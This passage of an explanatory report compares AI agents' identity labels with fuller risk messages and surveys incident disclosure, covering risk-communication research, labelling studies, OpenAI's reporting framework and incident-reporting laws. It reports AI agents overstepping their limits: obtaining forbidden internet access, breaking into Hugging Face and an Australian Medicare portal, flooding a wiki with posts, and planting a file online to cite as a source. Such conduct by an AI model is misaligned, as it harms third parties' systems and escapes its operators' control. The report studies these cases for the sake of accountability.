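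Fischhoff also warns against telling people much more than they need. He describes how Merz modelled a rational patient's choice about an operation on an artery in the neck and calculated how learning about each possible side effect would change it. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference. Fischhoff thinks doctors should not hide the others, but that their main duty is to make sure patients understand those few.

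### Finding out what people already believe

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, argue that a message should focus on what people need to know but do not know already. They complain that communicators typically ask technical experts what the public should hear and then ask other experts to approve the draft. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), Kara Morgan and Fischhoff set out a better procedure in five steps. Tallis could follow it like this:

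1. It asks people who maintain public datasets what decisions they face when an agent visits, and asks engineers what they know that bears on those decisions.
2. It draws a diagram of what causes what. The number of copies of the agent affects the number of requests per second, which together with the server's capacity determines whether the site slows down.
3. It interviews maintainers about how they think an agent could affect them, and lets them answer in their own words.
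4. It compares their answers with the diagram, and corrects the diagram if they know something the engineers missed.
5. It drafts a message and asks a few maintainers to think aloud as they read it. Then it revises the draft and tests it again.

The interviews nearly always bring surprises. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, people assumed that the gas contaminated a home for a long time, like toxic waste, but they could easily fix the problem. In Kenya, farmers rejected a disinfectant for chicken carcasses, and the experts had not realised that shoppers feared the chemicals.

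A recipient's existing beliefs also affect what she learns from an identity label. One maintainer may read "AI agent" and check her server's load, while another may think that AI makes no mistakes and believe everything in the email. Tallis would have to ask them to find out how they interpreted the label.

### Seven requirements, applied to the label

Four of the requirements in the table below (hazards, exposure, probability of harm and uncertainty) come from the National Research Council's 28-question checklist for a complete risk message. Severity comes from Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, who say risk analysis covers how severe a harm is as well as how likely it is. The council and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both want messages to emphasise practical action. The last requirement, a contact for questions, appears in the Minnesota Department of Health's *Checklist* for information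 about drinking water.

| Requirement | What the maintainer needs to know | What she learns from "I am an AI agent acting for Martin Keller" |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could go wrong, such as her website slowing down | Only that an AI is involved. She must already know what agents can do. |
| Likelihood | How often this happens on similar jobs | Nothing |
| Severity | How long an interruption might last and what it would affect | Nothing |
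| Exposure | How many requests the agent will send, and how fast | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | What Tallis does not know | Nothing |
| Protective action | How to slow the agent down or stop it | Nothing |
| Contact | Who can answer questions | A name, but no way to reach him |

The label partly meets two of the seven requirements. It helps answer one of the council's 28 questions, the one about who is responsible for the decision. Tallis could put a fuller label on its emails, with the company's name, a phone number and a job number. This would completely meet the last requirement but do little more to meet the others.

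This is a simplified test. The council's checklist also covers benefits and alternatives, which matter to the maintainer's decision too.

### A risk message for the same contact

With invented figures, a message that meets all seven requirements could read:

> An AI agent run by Tallis Software is collecting river levels from your website for Martin Keller. This could make your site slow down or stop responding. We know of 6 interruptions in our last 2,000 jobs, and the longest lasted 40 minutes. The agent has sent 1,900 requests today and may send 12,000 more by Friday, at no more than one a second. We do not know how much traffic your server can take, and other sites may have had problems without telling us. You can stop the agent by replying "stop" or blocking the name TallisResearch. You can speak to a person by calling 555 0142 and quoting job 7731.

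Keller's name isn't needed to meet any of the seven requirements. It is included because the European Commission wants agents to disclose whom they act for.

Tallis would need to know much more to write this message truthfully than to write the label:

| Part of the message | What Tallis needs |
|---|---|
| The site could slow down | A study of the ways its agents can harm websites |
| 6 interruptions in 2,000 jobs, the longest 40 minutes | Records of every job and every complaint, and a fixed definition of an interruption |
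| 1,900 requests so far, up to 12,000 more | A live count for this job, including any subagents, and an estimate based on similar jobs |
| No more than one request a second | Software that enforces the limit, whatever the model decides |
| What Tallis does not know | Staff who look for gaps in the records and are allowed to admit them |
| Reply "stop" | A tested way to halt the main agent and its subagents |
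| Call and quote the job number | Somebody who answers the phone and can find the job |

The limit on speed shows how writing a risk message can change the risk. Tallis cannot predict how many queries its agent will send, but it can make sure that they arrive slowly. If the agent sent 12,000 requests within an hour, they would average more than three a second. If the maintainer's server can handle only two a second, the site would struggle at that rate but have capacity to spare under the limit. The National Research Council also expects good risk communication to change how organisations manage risks, and advises them to start communicating before they make decisions.

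Rare harms are harder to describe. Suppose Tallis has never seen its agent try to break into a website in 2,000 jobs. The true rate could still be above zero. If the probability of an attempt on each job is `p`, the chance of seeing none is:

```
(1 − p)^2000
```

This chance falls to 5 percent when `p` is about 0.15 percent, or 3 divided by 2,000. Tallis can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.15 percent if it would have noticed any attempts and future jobs resemble past ones. At 10,000 jobs a year, a rate of 0.15 percent would mean 15 attempted break-ins. The council advises against putting such statistical limits in the message because they leave out other sources of uncertainty. It suggests giving the details in a supporting document that people can request.

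Tallis's lawyers may not want to send the message, because the owner of another website could cite "6 interruptions" as proof that Tallis knew about the danger. The National Research Council warns that liability concerns can make it difficult or impossible for an organisation to address what matters most to recipients.

### Which facts would change the maintainer's decision

Merz's approach also shows which facts in the message matter most. Suppose the maintainer thinks that serving the data to one more user is worth €5, and that an interruption would cost her €500 in time and complaints. If `p` is now the probability of an interruption, letting the agent continue is worth:

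```
€5 − p × €500
```

She should let it continue if `p` is below 1 percent and block it if `p` is higher.

- On Tallis's record of 6 interruptions in 2,000 jobs, `p` is 0.3 percent. Letting the agent continue is worth €3.50.
- If only one in five affected websites complained, there were really 30 interruptions, and `p` is 1.5 percent. Letting it continue would cost her €2.50 on average.
- If she knows that her server can easily handle one request a second, `p` is close to zero for her site, whatever happened elsewhere.

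The admission that some sites may not have reported problems could therefore reverse her decision, and so could the speed limit. Keller's name would not affect it unless she knew something about him, and the name Tallis would help only if she knew the company's record. She could therefore have an accurate identity label and still not know whether to block the agent.

### What happens to disclosures that the law requires

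A longer message is not always better. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) criticizes the whole practice of protecting people by requiring others to give them information. It attributes the failure to the politics behind such laws, the incentives of those who must disclose and, above all, the difficulty of using the information. It adds that the duties often harm the people they are meant to help. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Bubb's *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book on the subject, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

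Ben-Shahar's main example is the fine print that people click past. An identity label avoids this problem because even a busy maintainer can read one sentence. His criticism applies more to the risk message above, which is around a hundred words long. If ten operators sent her one every day, she would probably stop reading them. And if a law required such messages, operators might write most of them to protect themselves from lawsuits.

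Short labels also lose their effect because people stop noticing warnings they see often, as Gausen and colleagues point out. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 agent contacts, the maintainer would see more than 31 harmless labelled contacts for every harmful one, so she would be right to stop treating the label as a warning. The label also doesn't show whether the agent plans to send twelve queries or twelve thousand.

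Tallis could send the full risk message only for large jobs, perhaps those with more than 1,000 requests, and use the short label for the rest. The maintainer would then rarely see the full message, so she would know from its arrival that the job was unusual.

### What people conclude from a missing label

Labelling some items can make the others seem more trustworthy. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when only some false news headlines carried warnings, people thought the headlines without warnings were more accurate.

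AI labels can have a similar effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed participants in Germany Instagram-style posts with AI-generated images. Two kinds of label each made the labelled images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a typical image from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. Participants who had seen labelled images also found unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large and would move a typical image to about the 52nd percentile.

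*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern in two larger experiments, in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Unlabelled content seemed more authentic to people who had seen labels on some other posts. Labels also made people less likely to believe and share a post, even when its claims were true.

These studies tested images and posts, so applying them to an agent's email involves some guesswork. Still, it is plausible that once most honest operators label their agents' messages, people would take an unlabelled email as a sign that a human wrote it. Harmful agents that disclose nothing would then be trusted slightly more. Because the effect in the German study was small, this is a weak reason to give up labels, but it is a reason to tell people that some agents are unlabelled.

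As with headlines, labels seem to do little to help people tell true science posts from false ones. In a 2026 experiment, Lin and Zhang had 433 participants judge correct and incorrect texts, with and without an AI label. The label made correct texts seem less credible and, unexpectedly, made false ones seem more credible. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. It is hard to see how a label could help people tell true messages from false ones when its wording is the same on both.

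### What the label is good for

The label is still useful. People react to it, as the drop in perceived accuracy shows, and sometimes they need to be cautious. The maintainer might check whether the records really have a gap before she spends an hour explaining it. She might also look at her server's logs, find the 1,900 queries and work out the hazard herself.

If the label names the operator, she knows where to complain. The label also helps her check later messages. If Tallis discovers next week that its agent did something wrong on her site and emails to tell her, she can compare the job number in the email with the one she already has from the label. Otherwise the email might look like a scam, because she would never have heard of the company.

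The label is also cheap, and a new operator can use it truthfully from its first day, when it has no record of 2,000 jobs to report. Such an operator could go further without any statistics:

> An AI agent run by Tallis Software wrote this email. The agent is new, and we do not yet know how often it causes problems. It will send your website at most one request a second. To stop it, reply "stop" or call 555 0142 and quote job 7731.

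This version makes the uncertainty clear and covers exposure, protective action and contact. It leaves out likelihood and severity, which Tallis does not know yet. For most small jobs, it would be a sensible compromise between the bare label and the full risk message.

### Whether anybody claims that the label is a warning

Defenders of identity labels can object that this comparison is unfair because nobody meant the label as a warning. They are mostly right about the technology's developers. Meunier and Major, for instance, do not claim that a valid signature shows an agent is benign. California's 2019 bot law also deals with deception and does not require anyone to describe a danger.

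In its guidelines, the European Commission says the duties in Article 50 are meant to reduce the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation and fraud. It also says that knowing when AI is involved will help people "take informed decisions". In the Commission's view, then, the label reduces risks that arise when people do not realise they are dealing with an AI. It does not present the label as a description of what an agent might do to a recipient's systems.

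The claim about informed decisions is true of only some decisions. Knowing that the sender is an AI may be all the maintainer needs to decide how much effort to put into her reply or whether to mention something personal. To decide whether to block the agent or let it continue, she needs to know how likely an interruption is and how fast the agent sends requests, and Article 50 does not require Tallis to tell her either.

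## How outsiders learn of risks and incidents involving agents

The maintainer learns almost nothing from Tallis's label about what the agent could do to her website. She might find out in other ways, because AI companies publish documents about their models' risks, report serious incidents to regulators, write to organisations their agents have affected, and describe some incidents in public.

| Channel | Main readers | Content | Timing | Does it reach someone who is not a customer? |
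|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Customers, researchers, regulators | Test results, known misbehaviour, safeguards | Usually when a company releases a model | Only if she knows which model the agent uses and looks for the document |
| Reports to regulators | Public authorities | What happened and how the company responded | Days after the company discovers a serious incident | No, unless the authority passes something on |
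| Incident notices | The organisations affected | What an agent did to their systems | Whenever the company finds out and decides to write | Yes |
| Public incident reports | Anyone | One incident, often with its causes | Days to months afterwards | Only if she comes across the report |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems on seven features, including who submits reports, who receives them and whether anyone enforces the duty to report. The most important feature for the maintainer is who receives the reports, because only an incident notice reaches her without effort on her part.

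### System cards

Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, test results and risks, contain detailed evidence of how agents have misbehaved. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

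The maintainer would have trouble using any of this. Tallis may have built its agent on another company's model without telling her which one. Even if she found the right card, it would describe the model, not how many requests Tallis's software lets it send.

Outsiders also can't learn about the risks of a model still in testing from a card that comes out at release. Internal OpenAI models were behind both intrusions described next.

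### The attack on Hugging Face

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it should not have |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, but the people in charge do not know how significant the message board is |
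| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public, having notified Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave users a helpful warning about an autonomous agent system's attack on the company, even though the company did not know which model the system used. It described how the attackers got in and which kinds of data they reached, and said the company was still checking whether they had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, and gave an email address for questions. The warning covered the hazard, some of the uncertainty, protective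 action and a contact without identifying the attacker.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, four to seven days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. If the requests had pointed reliably to OpenAI, Hugging Face could also have phoned the company during that time. OpenAI might then have sooner stopped the agents, which were moving through its internal network until 19 July.

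Of the incidents here, this one makes the strongest case for an identity signal, but the signal would have had to stay attached to the agents' traffic along the whole route they took. The agents reached the internet by exploiting an internal server that OpenAI used to download software packages. They found Hugging Face users' credentials online, and one agent had used an application on another company's cloud to set up a base for later attacks. If OpenAI had signed everything that left its network, the signature might have reached only that cloud company.

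The rest of the delay came from detection. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had also seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI went public about a day after it made the connection, so the decision to notify added very little to the delay.

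### The Medicare portal

An Australian organisation did not notice when an agent broke into its system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November 2026. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Many reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States, but it was early on 19 June in eastern Australia.

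| Period, in Australian time | Length | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet found the intrusion in its records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew about it but had not told the government |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email waited in an inbox that staff checked once a day |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, assessed the report before telling the national cyber security agency |

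It took nine days from the arrival of the email for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office.

The email was fairly informative. OpenAI's security team explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model had also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it accessed patient records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But the company sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

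The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early notices may contain mistakes, and sending many of them may waste recipients' time. In this case, though, two sentences about the weakness in the portal would have let Services Australia start fixing it before somebody else found it.

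No identity signal would have shortened those 29 days, because OpenAI already knew the agent was its own. A signature might have shortened the first 54, but only if someone had seen it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If the portal's security software had flagged the agent's unusual commands, a signature would have told staff which company to call that day. Without such an alert, probably nobody would have read OpenAI's name in the logs.

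### The American agencies and the wiki

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI said it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks", but gives no exact dates. The requests to the Department of Education's website, which Transluce linked to OpenAI's agents, date from 17 June. If OpenAI notified the department at about the same time as the other agencies, the notice came at least two months after the requests.

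Identity signals would also have had a limited effect on this delay, because the requests reached the department through the Portuguese web archive. The delay came partly from OpenAI's review of its records and partly from its choice of which cases to handle first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was prioritising incidents by severity and had not disclosed some as quickly as it would have liked.

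Ordering the work by severity is sensible, but OpenAI can judge severity only from the information it has. An agency may know that a page its server returned was never meant to be public, or that an odd request coincided with a fault, and could tell OpenAI if it heard about the activity early.

A notice also does not prove a break-in. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) explains that OpenAI may write about a design problem or weakness that the organisation might want to fix. OpenAI told Chicago that its technology had obtained public information from a municipal website, and city officials said there was no sign that it had reached anything sensitive.

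On the German wiki, the account names that referred to OpenAI gave some indication of the agents' identity. But the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), so hardly anyone was around to see the roughly 17,000 posts.

Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said this was because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may have been a fair reason not to publish another research report, but it was not a good reason to leave the wiki's owner uninformed, since he had 17,000 unwanted posts on his site regardless of how OpenAI classified them.

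### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for disclosing cases in which its models act against their intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They place each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

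| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may require notifying third parties | No fixed date |

The cases that matter most to outsiders will therefore probably have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the third track, which is meant particularly for cases involving third parties. The Medicare case probably would have too.

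OpenAI could promise to privately notify an affected organisation within, for example, three business days of finding evidence that an agent had got into the organisation's systems. It has good reasons not to set a deadline for a full public report on a complicated intrusion, because investigators need time and publishing too early could draw attention to a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Neither reason applies much to a private notice.

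OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In the oldest case, from October 2025, OpenAI was testing how well a model could cite public data, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. When the model could not find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that file as its source. In another case, from April 2026, an agent put files on the public internet to share them with other agents, although their instructions were to use only local files.

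A maintainer who read these reports would learn about hazards she might not have imagined, such as an agent planting a document online and then citing it, but not how likely those hazards are. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often its models misbehave.

The framework is also only one company's policy. OpenAI says no industry-wide standard exists and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

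### Incident reports that the law requires

The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. The EU's rule is in Article 55 of the AI Act. California's is in SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's is in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
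|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | A critical safety incident, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk | A similar list of critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
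| Addressee | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Must the developer tell affected parties? | No | No | No |

A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, separate from the code on marking AI-generated content, adds specific deadlines to the EU's rule. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI signed it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case does not clearly fit either of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

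The Medicare case would probably not count under SB 53 either. Nobody died or was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the agents that attacked Hugging Face met this condition, but it would be much harder to argue that an agent looking up medical spending did.

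Even if a case clearly met one of these conditions, the company would report it to an authority, not to the organisation whose systems the agent had entered. This suits the laws' main purpose, since regulators need to spot dangerous models and can compare reports from several companies. Whether the victim is told then depends on the company or the regulator.

The duties also fall on model developers. Tallis uses another company's model, so it would normally have no duty to report under Article 55, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if its agent took the maintainer's website offline for a week. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but an agent that looks up river levels is not a high-risk system.

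Data breach laws may cover part of the gap. They generally require the organisation that held people's personal data to tell them if somebody has accessed it. If the agent had opened patient records, Services Australia would have had to inform the patients, but could only have done so after learning of the intrusion itself. A late notice from the operator therefore also delays any notices that depend on it.

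Under SB 53, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. But the maintainer of a small website who suspects an agent would have to know that a powerful model was involved and that the harm met the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Most of what an agent might do to such a site would not meet that definition.

### Connecting an identifier to an incident notice

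Aircraft tail numbers are a model for connecting these channels. Each number identifies one aircraft, and regulators and operators can use it to look up that aircraft's maintenance and past incidents. The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues propose could do much the same for AI agents.

Suppose Tallis's agent sends its job number, 7731, with every signed request. A week later, Tallis finds in its own records that the agent tried to get into a closed part of the maintainer's website. It could write to her:

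> On 14 October, an agent run by Tallis Software tried four times to open a password-protected page on your website. You can find the attempts in your logs between 09:12 and 09:20 UTC, under job 7731. We believe all four failed, but we cannot see whether anything changed on your server. We ask that you check the accounts that can open that page. You can reach a person on 555 0142. We are still investigating and will write again by 30 October.

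She could check this notice in a few minutes:

1. She searches her logs for job 7731 and finds the requests.
2. She compares their times and addresses with the ones in the notice.
3. If Tallis has signed the notice with the key it used for the requests, she checks both signatures against the same published key.

A scammer who had never seen her logs would not know the job number. Services Australia's staff received an unexpected email, without a reference number, about a weakness in their server and had to confirm that the weakness was real. A reference number could have quickly shown them where to look and that the sender knew about real requests, though they would still have had to do some of the checking themselves.

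Parts of such a system already exist, mostly without any connection to an agent's ID:

| Link | What exists now | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Contact address | Many organisations publish one for security reports, and SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to give the public a way to contact them when they release one | A contact address that software can find from a signed request, as in the draft Signature Agent Card |
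| Risk summary | System cards for many released models | An agent ID that links to the right card and to earlier incidents |
| Reference number | Public databases with an entry for each incident | A number that appears both in the recipient's logs and in a later notice |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of these databases. Its entry *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) classifies the Hugging Face attack as an AI incident and lists the industry and the kinds of people affected. The maintainer could read such an entry, but it would not help her match an agent in her logs to the incident.

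The usefulness of an incident history depends on which incidents it covers. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could link to incidents involving one running copy, one user, or a whole version of a system. The copy on job 7731 started work this week, so its record would be empty, which might look reassuring. Incidents from all copies of Tallis's agent would give the maintainer a better idea of the risk, although other clients' jobs may have little in common with job 7731.

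The records must also last long enough. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should stay accessible after an agent stops, and note that financial institutions have to keep some records for fixed periods. The Medicare notice arrived 83 days after the intrusion. If Tallis deleted its job records after 30 days, or the maintainer deleted her logs, the number in a notice that late could no longer be matched to them.

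Finally, a public link could expose the recipient. If anyone who looked up job 7731 could read which page the agent had attacked and how, the maintainer's website might attract more attackers before she had fixed it. Tallis could give her the details immediately but, until she confirmed that the site was safe, limit the public record to a short entry such as "attempted to open a protected page, October 2026".
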